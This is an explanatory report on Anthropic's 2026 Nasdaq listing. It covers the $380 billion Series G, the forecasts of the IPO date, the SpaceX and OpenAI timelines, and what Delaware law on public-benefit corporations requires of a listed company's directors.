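# Anthropic's stock market listing: what was expected after the $380 billion Series G, and what going public required of a public-benefit corporation

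## What was expected in February 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chatbot, and businesses build it into their own software. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president.

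Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit ..."

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that day. For almost six years before that, the company had belonged to its founders, its staff and investors it had chosen. When it closed a very large private funding round nine months before the listing, people could only guess when it would go public. Several of their guesses are on record and can now be checked against the actual date.

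### The Series G

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from private investors. The round was called the Series G because startups letter their funding rounds in order. It was led by GIC, which invests part of Singapore's national reserves, and Coatue, an American investment firm. Five more firms co-led the round and about thirty others took part, according to Anthropic (2026), which said it would spend the money on research, products and computing infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) counted the deal among the largest private funding rounds in tech history.

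The investors valued the company at $380 billion post-money, meaning that the valuation included the $30 billion just raised. In January, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported a valuation of $350 billion "before the new investment", when Anthropic was seeking only $10 billion. The round tripled in size over the next five weeks while the pre-investment valuation stayed the same, which suggests that more investors wanted to buy at that price than the company had first planned for.

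The new investors paid $30 billion for a little under 8% of Anthropic. The $380 billion valuation applies the price of their shares to all the others, hardly any of which changed hands. Private investors also tend to get rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being paid first if someone buys the company, so the price they pay can overstate what the other shares are worth. Still, the valuation had doubled in five months. eWeek's *Anthropic Eyes $10B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026) puts it at $183 billion in the previous round, in September 2025. GIC, one of the buyers, already had some knowledge of the company because it had invested in that earlier round (GIC, 2026).

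Other buyers had mixed motives. The $30 billion included part of an investment of up to $15 billion that Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised in November 2025. O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*, an Associated Press story, noted that the same deal would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A supplier that expects a large order in return has less reason to care about the price of the shares. GIC and Coatue expected no such order, so their willingness to pay the same price is better evidence of what Anthropic was worth.

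### What $14 billion of run-rate revenue means

Anthropic announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion alongside the valuation. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $1.17 billion in one month can report $14 billion without having earned that much in any year. Anthropic did not say what period it had scaled up.

Run-rate revenue is easy to misread. O'Brien treated it as a forecast, writing that Anthropic was on track for sales of $14 billion "over the next year". A run rate is close to both last year's and next year's revenue when sales are steady, but Anthropic said its run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At that pace, the run rate is far above revenue for the previous twelve months and, if the growth continues, far below revenue for the next twelve. Growth did continue, and by June the company expected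 revenue of $10.9 billion from the second quarter alone, according to Bloomberg reporting repeated by Fortune (2026).

A run rate can also overstate future revenue. It assumes that customers will pay as much next month as they did last month, but customers who pay by use have no obligation to.

Investors in February were therefore paying about 27 times run-rate revenue for a company that was not yet profitable. They were betting on its growth, and most of the evidence for that growth concerned business customers. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year on an annualised basis, up from a dozen two years before. Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, had a run rate above $2.5 billion, which had more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026. All of these numbers came from an Anthropic press release. As long as the company stayed private, it could choose which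 numbers to publish and did not need an outside auditor to sign them.

### What a company gains and gives up by listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company usually creates new shares and sells them through investment banks, which find buyers and help set the price. The money from the new shares goes to the company. Founders, staff and earlier investors may also sell some of their own shares in the offering and keep the proceeds. Once trading begins, investors trade with each other, and the company gets nothing from those trades.

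Most buyers in a large IPO are institutions such as pension funds and asset managers. Retail investors, who are individuals buying for themselves, generally get a smaller part. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic eventually set aside up to 20% of its offering for them.

The most obvious benefit of listing is that a company can raise money from far more investors than any private round can reach. Listing also gives staff and early backers a market in which to sell their shares. Neither benefit was urgent for Anthropic in February 2026, because it had just raised $30 billion privately. It was also arranging a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price, so that some employees could sell at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender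 Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Some companies in that position have stayed private for years.

The argument for listing soon was Anthropic's planned spending. Late in 2025 it had announced plans for $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, and eWeek pointed out that it had not disclosed how it would finance them. That project alone would cost more than the Series G had raised. A company that expects to need such sums repeatedly has good reason to want access to the public markets, even just after a record private round.

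A company that goes public first gives up privacy, because it must by law publish its accounts. Outsiders would learn for the first time whether Anthropic made a profit, as Manx Radio put it when the company later announced its plans. Angelo Bochanis, an associate at Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches IPOs, told O'Brien that private investors had kept paying more as valuations multiplied, but that on the public markets "a single earnings report could tank a stock." A listed company's valuation changes every trading day, in view of its staff, customers and rivals, rather than only when it chooses to raise money.

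A company that goes public ordinarily also gives up some control, because shares usually carry votes. This is the delicate part for a PBC, because once its shares are listed it can no longer turn away investors who dislike its mission. The new owners may press for returns at the expense of the stated benefit, or they may take the benefit seriously and pay less for the shares because of it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the second possibility, and judged Anthropic's legal purpose a bigger matter for investors than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Google's old motto, "Don't be evil."

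### The forecasts

Reports of a possible listing predated the Series G. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that had worked on Google's IPO, for an offering that could come as soon as 2026. Fortune (2025) repeated the report and included the company's response that it had not "made any decisions about when or even whether to go public."

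The forecast that stuck was a longer one of 12 to 18 months. It appeared in January 2026, when the New York Times reported on the talks that led to the Series G and other outlets summarised its story. On 8 January, eWeek wrote of "growing speculation" that Anthropic was preparing for an IPO within that time. Outlook Business' *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $10 Bn at About $350 Bn Valuation* said the company itself was preparing for a "possible IPO" over the same period. Both articles rely on the Times for the funding talks, but neither expressly credits it with the 12 to 18 months. They also differ on whether the figure describes outsiders' speculation or the company's own preparations, and they don't establish that Anthropic had set it as a target.

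Counted from early January 2026, the range runs from January to July 2027. The actual listing came before it had even opened.

A shorter estimate had already been published when the Series G closed. The Wall Street Journal had reported the week before that Anthropic had told financial partners it was open to listing by the end of 2026, as Capital Brief noted in its story on the round. Quartz also wrote of an offering "possibly later this year". Expectations in February 2026 therefore varied, and November would have seemed early only to a reader who followed just the longer forecast. The Journal's report was better grounded than that forecast because it described what Anthropic was telling the people it would need for an IPO, though being open to a listing was still far from deciding on one.

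The day after Anthropic's announcement, O'Brien quoted the analyst Bochanis on Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company: "These are the three biggest names that could go public this year." The ranking came from Renaissance Capital's list of the most valuable private firms. SpaceX, which had recently merged with Musk's AI company xAI, was first, OpenAI was second at $500 billion, and Anthropic was third. Bochanis did not predict that any of them would list, or when, but the quote shows how the market saw the year ahead, with three companies of unheard-of size all likely to ask the same public investors for money.

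Bochanis also thought that whichever company listed first would have "an opportunity to raise even more money" and would benefit from the publicity. SpaceX was the first of the three to list, in June 2026, with a $75 billion offering. Listing second did not visibly hurt Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

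Anthropic's silence in February is very weak evidence about its plans. American securities law limits what a company may say to build interest in its shares before it has filed for an offering, so a company with firm plans will say much the same in public as a company with none. Reporters therefore relied on unnamed people close to the company, some of whom presumably had shares to sell or fees to earn.

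### From private funding to a listed company

The road from a private round to a public listing has a fairly fixed order in the United States, and Anthropic followed it.

1. The company raises private money, round by round, from investors it has picked. The Series G belongs here.
2. It prepares. Lawyers put its legal affairs in order, auditors go through several years of accounts, and the company chooses the banks that will sell the shares. Anthropic had engaged its law firm by December 2025.
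3. It sends a draft of its Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of the securities markets. The S-1 is the registration statement for an IPO and contains the prospectus, the document that describes the business and its risks to buyers. The draft may be confidential. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one, with no price and no number of shares, and said that this gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review."
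4. The SEC's staff comment on the draft and the company revises it. They look at whether the disclosure is adequate, and take no view on whether the shares are worth buying. The company then files the S-1 publicly, which Anthropic did on 26 October 2026.
5. Executives present the company to large investors, in what bankers call a roadshow. The banks collect orders, and the company agrees a price with them, normally on the evening before trading starts. Anthropic did so on 18 November.
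6. The shares begin to trade, in Anthropic's case the next day.
7. The company now reports its results every quarter. Its staff and earlier investors commonly have to wait some months before they may sell, under agreements known as lock-ups, and when those run out a large number of shares can reach the market at once.

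## Choosing when to list

The rules fix the order of these steps but not their dates. A company decides when to begin and can stop at any point until it agrees a price with the banks. Anthropic said it had made no decision as of December 2025. The draft it submitted in June 2026 did not commit the company to listing, and at least two reported target dates passed in late summer before it listed on 19 November.

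### Reasons to go early and reasons to wait

The cost of computing power was Anthropic's main reason to list quickly. One agreement, with SpaceX, could cost it tens of billions of dollars over three years, according to *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*, an August Bloomberg story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. By 2 November, Anthropic was reporting nearly $900 billion in total spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is far more than any private funding round has raised.

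But Anthropic was not short of cash. On 28 May it announced its $65 billion Series H, more than twice the size of the Series G three months earlier. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, a research firm's commentary on the June filing, judged that the company already had "more money than it can spend". That can only have been true for a while, because the Series H would cover about 7% of the commitments disclosed in November. Revenue will presumably pay for much of the rest, but over several years. The need for capital was therefore a good reason to list within a year or two, but did little to favour a particular month.

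Much the same applies to staff and early backers, who could sell their stakes more easily after a listing (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). Lock-ups would keep many of them from selling for months after the listing, so a short delay mattered little to them unless the price fell in the meantime.

The benefit of going first depended on the date, because it depended on what OpenAI had done by then. Bochanis, the Renaissance Capital analyst, had said in February that the first company to list could raise more money and would get the publicity. Axios disagreed in June, arguing that Wall Street already knew both companies very well. It also expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, which would let investors compare the two. But OpenAI kept its filing confidential throughout. In November, investors who wanted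 shares in a company that mainly builds AI models had only one very large new offering available, so going first was a bigger advantage than Axios had expected.

On the other hand, Anthropic had benefited from waiting in the spring. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, so each dollar it raised in May diluted existing owners well under half as much as a dollar raised in February. The argument for waiting holds only while the company keeps growing. Bochanis had also warned that public investors can punish a stock for a single earnings report, and a company that waits too long may have to report a disappointing quarter before it has sold any shares to them.

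### From the law firm to the draft filing

Anthropic made some of its preparations well before the press covered them. Fortune reported in December 2025 that the company had hired Wilson Sonsini, and added that it had hired a chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, in 2024. Rao came from Airbnb and later led the briefings for investors.

Specific dates began to appear in the last week of March 2026. Pau and Muppidi's *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter*, published in The Information, reported that executives had discussed listing between October and December. Banks competing for the work expected the offering to raise more than $60 billion. Within a day, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that October was the earliest month under consideration and that Anthropic had held early talks with Wall Street banks about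 leading roles in the offering.

After the Series H, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* described a company heading for a "likely Wall Street debut". Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 confidentially. A confidential submission lets a company work through the SEC's comments without showing rivals its accounts, and it can drop the plan later without having published them. Anthropic was therefore accurate in calling this an "option". It also made the offering conditional on "market conditions and other factors", which left all its choices open.

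Most observers expected Anthropic to go through with the listing. Analysts at Wedbush Securities wrote that "this has turned into a race to reach public markets", in a note quoted by NHPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). By August, Anthropic was planning to publish its filing as soon as the end of that month and expected to raise at least as much as the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to the Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In briefings for investors at the time, Rao avoided discussing the company's valuation.

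### Why October became November

The date slipped in two stages, and people familiar with the plans gave a different explanation for each.

On 4 September Reuters reported that Anthropic would publish its prospectus in late September, not the following week as two of its sources had expected. Marketing would start in mid-October at the earliest, and the listing would follow days before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Gulf Times carried the story as *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026), which says Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that a company can draw on, repay and draw on again. The banks' analysts would meet the company only after the facility was arranged, and companies usually leave a few weeks between those meetings and publishing the prospectus. The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before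 the US midterm elections* called the facility "the gate". The planned loan had grown from the target of roughly $10 billion that Bloomberg reported in August.

Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported a further move, to November. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, some of Anthropic's advisers thought a November date would leave time to show investors third-quarter results and so prove how well the company was competing. A second Chinese summary, 新浪网's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026), links the delay to OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September and adds that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model of its own before the IPO.

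The advisers' explanation fits the SEC's rules on how recent the accounts in a prospectus must be. Accounts running to the end of June go out of date after about four and a half months, around 12 November. Anthropic could have listed in October on its second-quarter figures, which were excellent. It chose the second half of November instead, which meant including third-quarter figures. It made that choice before the quarter had ended, so the advisers were counting on results nobody had yet seen in full.

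Another possible reason for the delay was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic in the second week of September and warned publicly that AI companies were moving recklessly. Dario Amodei responded by calling for the whole industry to slow down. That would have been an awkward moment to sell shares, but the Journal's sources said that Anthropic had settled on November before Coxon spoke out. If they were right, Anthropic made the decision in the few days between his warning and 4 September, when Reuters' sources were still describing a listing before the elections. People close to the company would also want investors to believe this account. It is plausible, since the need for third-quarter figures is enough to explain the date, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

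凤凰网 reported that some investors planned to ask how slower model releases would affect Anthropic's finances and valuation. Advisers and existing shareholders, who stood to gain from a successful IPO, said the models already on sale would keep earning money. One investor, who also stood to gain, thought it was useful that Anthropic had stated its position on safety before it had public shareholders to answer to.

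Anthropic's advisers had hoped the third-quarter results would help sell the listing, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results when the company added them to its S-1 on 2 November. Revenue rose by a little under half from the second quarter, to $17 billion, after more than doubling from the first quarter to the second. Executives had already spent part of October at the company's headquarters trying to "assuage concerns" among major investors, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

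The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* concluded in October that the company seemed to have "waited too late", because slower growth would probably limit its valuation. That is a reasonable judgement about price, since investors had talked in September of about $2 trillion and the IPO price implied a good deal less. But if Anthropic had listed in October, it would have sold shares on the strength of its second quarter and then reported the third-quarter slowdown within weeks, in its first earnings report as a listed company, which is the situation Bochanis had described. People who bought in October would have borne the loss, and some might have sued. The delay probably cost Anthropic money, but it gave buyers a fairer picture of the company.

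### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX moved much faster. It submitted its draft confidentially in April, published it on 20 May and aimed to start trading on 12 June. Those dates deserve some caution because they come from askhoma.pages.dev's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, an unsigned repost that credits Reuters for the June target, but NHPR also places the public filing in late May. SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Its $75 billion offering grew to about $86 billion after the banks used their option to sell extra shares.

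SpaceX planned for 23 days between publishing its prospectus and the start of trading, and Anthropic took 24. The confidential stage before that differed much more, lasting at most seven weeks for SpaceX and 21 weeks for Anthropic. The credit facility and the wait for third-quarter figures explain part of the gap, and Anthropic's unusual system of control may explain some more. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in August Anthropic was still considering whether to give its co-founders shares with extra votes. The company could hardly publish a prospectus before deciding who would control it.

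OpenAI began preparing to go public at almost the same time as Anthropic, then stopped. In May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was aiming to list in the autumn. A federal court had just removed a large obstacle by dismissing a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of betraying its original nonprofit mission. OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June. On 10 June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) relayed a message from Sam Altman, the chief executive, that already allowed for a listing in 2027.

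By the end of June, OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, attributed this to Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation. In July, Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* instead cited the state of the stock market and the company's growing losses. On 20 August, The Next Web reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, noted that Anthropic was by then ahead on revenue.

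On 11 September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026 and gave a new reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year. Coxon's resignation may have settled the matter, but it can't have been the original cause, because OpenAI had already been leaning towards 2027 for more than two months. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present problems.

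But if Altman was right about the timing, his argument also applied to Anthropic. Its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and its charter names responsible development as its purpose, yet it went ahead ten weeks later. Its advisers reportedly discussed the date in relation to quarterly results.

OpenAI instead turned to private investors again. In early November it was working on a round of about $30 billion, which it hoped to complete before Anthropic listed, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Some of Anthropic's shareholders had feared in September that a private raise as large as OpenAI's previous one, which exceeded $120 billion, would draw money away from Anthropic's IPO, but the new round was less of a threat at about a quarter of that size. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 4 November that the company would be ready to list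 in 2027. CNBC's report on the eve of Anthropic's debut, carried in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, also gave 2027 as the likely year for OpenAI's listing. At the start of December OpenAI was still private, with a confidential draft at the SEC and no announced date.

Two of the three companies that Bochanis named in February listed in 2026, although Wedbush's analysts had described all three in June as "set to go public later this year".

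### How the forecasts did

The forecast of 12 to 18 months was wrong whether counted from early January or from the Series G. Counted from the Series G, it runs from February to August 2027. The listing came 280 days (about nine months) after the round, 12 weeks before that window opened. Reuters was closer. On the day the round was announced, it reported that an offering could come as early as 2026, according to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic Raises $30 Billion at $380 Billion Valuation, Eyes IPO This Year* (2026).

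Early in the year, the median forecast on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events, was that Anthropic would list in June 2027. That was about seven months late. But a median only means that users thought an earlier date and a later one equally likely, so a listing in 2026 may have surprised them less than the gap suggests. Traders on Kalshi, which uses real money, put the chance that Anthropic would list before OpenAI at 72% at the time. They had the order right, though one result isn't enough to judge whether 72% was accurate.

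In August, Sarah Friar, the CFO of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told her company's staff that Anthropic could list as early as September, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*.

| Forecast made | Source | Expected listing | Compared with 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | eWeek, Outlook Business | In 12 to 18 months | At least 7 weeks too late |
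| Early 2026 | Manifold median | June 2027 | About 7 months too late |
| 12 February | Reuters, in Slashdot | As early as 2026 | Right year |
| 26 March | Pau and Muppidi | As soon as the fourth quarter | Right quarter |
| 27 March | Bloomberg | As soon as October | 3 to 7 weeks too early |
| 2 June | Axios | Mid-August, at SpaceX's pace | 3 months too early |
| August | Friar, in Kanchwala | As early as September | 7 to 11 weeks too early |
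| 4 September | Reuters, in Gulf Times | Days before 3 November | About 3 weeks too early |
| 18 September | Wall Street Journal, in 凤凰网 | November | Right month |

From late March onwards, every forecast that missed was too early. The wording explains most of this. "As soon as October" gives the earliest possible date if nothing goes wrong, and in an offering of this size something usually takes longer than planned. Such a forecast is wrong only if the company lists sooner. Readers tend to remember the month and forget the "as soon as", and then treat a normal delay as a sign of trouble. Reuters noted in September that companies often adjust their IPO schedules.

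The unnamed sources seem to have been honest about the plans they knew of, but they couldn't know whether those plans would hold. Some also had a stake in the story. The bankers who told The Information to expect more than $60 billion were competing for work on the deal, so they had little reason to describe it as small or distant. The stories by The Information and Bloomberg appeared within a day of each other and both drew on people who knew about the talks with banks, so the second added less evidence than it seemed to. Still, The Information's forecast has held up best of the early ones. It picked the right three-month period almost eight months ahead, while Reuters in February had given a window of most of a year.

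### Nine months instead of eighteen

Several changes after February could explain a faster listing. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion to $47 billion by late May and $65 billion by the end of July. In the second quarter it made an adjusted operating profit, which left out some costs, so it could offer investors more than a promise of future profits. SpaceX showed in June that the market could absorb an offering of $75 billion. From late June, OpenAI looked less and less likely to compete for the same money that autumn.

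All of this made a 2026 listing easier, but it may not have brought the date forward. The Financial Times in December, the Wall Street Journal in February and The Information in March had reported that Anthropic might list in 2026. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had late 2026 in mind from the start, roughly kept to it, and never planned on the 12 to 18 months. The year's growth had a clearer effect on the size of the offering. In March, bankers expected it to raise more than $60 billion, and CBS News reported that it raised $81.3 billion in November. That total exceeded the $68.5 billion that Milwaukee Sun reported on the eve of trading because Anthropic sold more shares than the 825 million it had first offered.

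## What Delaware law asks of a listed public-benefit corporation

The people who paid that $81.3 billion bought shares in a PBC, and Delaware law determines what they can demand of its directors. An American company can choose which state's company law governs it, wherever its offices are, and Anthropic chose Delaware. Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) studied all nineteen PBCs that went public before 2024 and found that every one had also chosen Delaware. Federal securities law covers what a listed company must disclose, while state law covers the duties of its directors.

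Delaware's rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of its General Corporation Law, 361 to 368, under the
subchapter title *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware company law also applies to a PBC, except where these sections add to it or differ from it. Some of the rules are compulsory, while others are options that a company usually adopts through its charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and share classes.

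| Subject | What the law requires | What the law permits |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (section 362) | At least one specific public benefit, and a heading that identifies the company as a PBC | A free choice of benefit; "PBC" in the company's name |
| Share certificates (364) | A conspicuous note that the company is a PBC | |
| Directors' decisions (365) | Balancing three sets of interests | A charter clause that treats failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty |
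| Notices of stockholder meetings (366) | A statement that the company is a PBC | |
| Report on the benefit (366) | One to stockholders at least every two years | More frequent reports, publication, an outside standard or certificate |
| Suits over balancing (367) | Plaintiffs with a minimum stake | A charter promise to pay the plaintiffs' costs |
| Dropping PBC status (general company law) | Approval by the board and by a majority of the votes | A higher majority, if the charter sets one |

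Listing changes almost none of this. The main exception is the minimum stake stockholders need to bring a lawsuit, which for Anthropic's fell from billions of dollars to $2 million.

### The benefit and the balancing duty

Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduced negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. Its examples range from artistic and religious to scientific and technological effects. The charter must name a "specific" benefit, but no official checks how specific it is. Anthropic's benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, covers almost everyone and leaves its directors to decide what "responsible" means.

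The central rule, section 365(a), requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank these interests. Suppose Anthropic's directors had to decide whether to release a model that would earn a great deal but that some staff thought unsafe. They would have to consider the revenue, the people the model might harm and the charter's call for responsible development, and use their own judgement about which should take priority.

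Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately aim for its long-term value to stockholders, and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end, as Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). But Dammann notes that an ordinary board can usually protect itself by declaring that treating staff or neighbours well will eventually benefit stockholders. The PBC form matters when directors can't honestly say that, because they expect a decision to cost stockholders money even in the long run.

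The test for meeting this duty is lenient. Under section 365(b), the law deems directors to have done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors are informed if they took enough care to learn the relevant facts, and disinterested if they had no personal conflict of interest. A decision fails the last condition only if no sensible person would approve it.

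Under section 365(c), a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Without that rule, a plaintiff could cite the shares owned by Dario and Daniela Amodei, both directors, to challenge them whenever they weighed profit against the mission.

A board would pass the test if it held back a profitable model on safety grounds. It would also pass if it read its safety staff's objections, rejected them for a sensible reason and released the model. Delaware law therefore allows Anthropic's directors to put the mission ahead of profit, but it gives them almost as much freedom to put profit first.

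People outside the company cannot enforce the duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to someone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Dammann gives the example of a PBC whose charter promises to support a particular city's economy. If the company does nothing for the city, the city can't sue. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but being a beneficiary doesn't give someone the right to sue. Someone injured by a product may have a claim under other laws, but not under this one.

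### The report every two years

Stockholders can at least ask how the company is doing on its mission. Section 366 entitles them to a statement, at least every two years, on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include:

1. the objectives the board has set for promoting them;
2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
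3. objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives; and
4. an assessment of that success.

The first two items are weak because the board sets both the goal and the measure. A PBC could choose the number of safety reports it publishes as its standard and truthfully state that it had published every one it planned. Its stockholders would still not know whether its products had become safer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story from the week before the listing, experts likewise said Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

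A PBC may take two years to produce each statement on its mission, while a listed company reports its financial results every quarter. The law doesn't require an auditor to check the statement or the company to publish it, and section 366 sets no penalty for a poor one. However, a statement sent to every stockholder of a large listed company will soon become public.

A PBC's charter or bylaws can require it to issue statements more often than the law requires, publish them, or have an outside body certify its record. Twelve of the nineteen companies in Dammann's study, or their subsidiaries, had a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental impact. Such a certificate gives investors an independent opinion of what the company has done so far, but does not bind it to continue.

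### Who may sue, before and after listing

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million minimum therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

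With about 13.09 billion Anthropic shares at the IPO price of $83, the sums are:

- 2% of 13.09 billion shares is about 262 million shares, worth some $21.7 billion.
- $2 million divided by $83 is about 24,100 shares.

The listing therefore cut the minimum holding needed to sue by a factor of more than 10,000. While Anthropic was private, only its largest stockholders, alone or as a group, could have brought a suit. Most had bought their shares in negotiated deals and had little reason to oppose the company publicly. After the listing, a small charitable foundation could sue, and so could 241 people with 100 shares each, acting together. The number of shares needed falls as the share price rises.

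The minimum applies to every kind of suit. It may once have covered only derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company, since the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had section 367 under the heading "Derivative suits". The present wording, which dates from 2020, also covers suits that stockholders bring in their own name, so a small investor can't avoid the minimum that way. Derivative plaintiffs must also meet the ordinary conditions for such suits, including having owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging, so an activist couldn't buy $2 million of stock and then bring a derivative suit over an earlier decision.

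Stockholders who meet these conditions will still find it hard to win. They have to allege facts showing that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was indefensible. They will rarely have the board papers that would prove any of this.

Stockholders who win such a suit may still get no money. Dammann observes that neglect of a public benefit often causes them no financial loss to recover. If a board cut its safety research and the share price rose, for example, the plaintiffs would gain. Charters also commonly waive directors' personal liability for damages, except where they acted disloyally or in bad faith. All seventeen PBC charters that Dammann compared with those of ordinary companies contained such a waiver. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter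 provides otherwise. Plaintiffs could still ask a judge to stop or reverse a decision, but they would have to show that the directors had failed the lenient test.

A PBC could make it easier for stockholders to hold it to its mission, for example by promising to pay their legal costs. None of the nineteen charters included such a provision.

### The first court ruling

A court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created this type of corporation and less than three months before Anthropic published its S-1. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) sets out the facts.

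MPower was short of cash in early 2025. Its loan agreements required it to hold a minimum balance by 31 January, and it had failed to raise the money elsewhere. Two of its lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, already owned about a quarter of its shares. They offered $15 million and then, one day before the deadline, $20 million with a right to convert their debt into shares. Converting would give them nearly 85% of the company, at a lower price per share than in its latest funding round.

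The board let a committee of three directors decide. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved a deal in which the lenders would provide about $28 million. Other stockholders, whose combined stake could shrink from 74.5% to 15%, got no vote. Some sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better price.

They relied on a rule from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, under which directors who sell control of a company must get the best value reasonably available for its stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule does not apply to PBC directors. A duty to pursue only the price would contradict their duty to balance price with other interests.

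Cook left open whether judges should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balancing was within a range of reasonableness. He didn't need to decide, because he found that the committee had met the test in section 365(b). The plaintiffs accepted that the committee's members were disinterested. To show that the members were uninformed, the plaintiffs had to address all three interests that a PBC board balances, but their complaint dealt only with price. They argued too late that no balancing had taken place, and they offered nothing to support the claim.

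Cook read the remaining condition, about sound judgement, as a ban on waste, which in company law means giving something away for essentially nothing. MPower had received money it badly needed, so this was not waste. In 2024 Dammann had described the condition as a generously worded test of reasonableness. Cook's reading is even more lenient towards directors, because a deal can be quite unreasonable without being waste.

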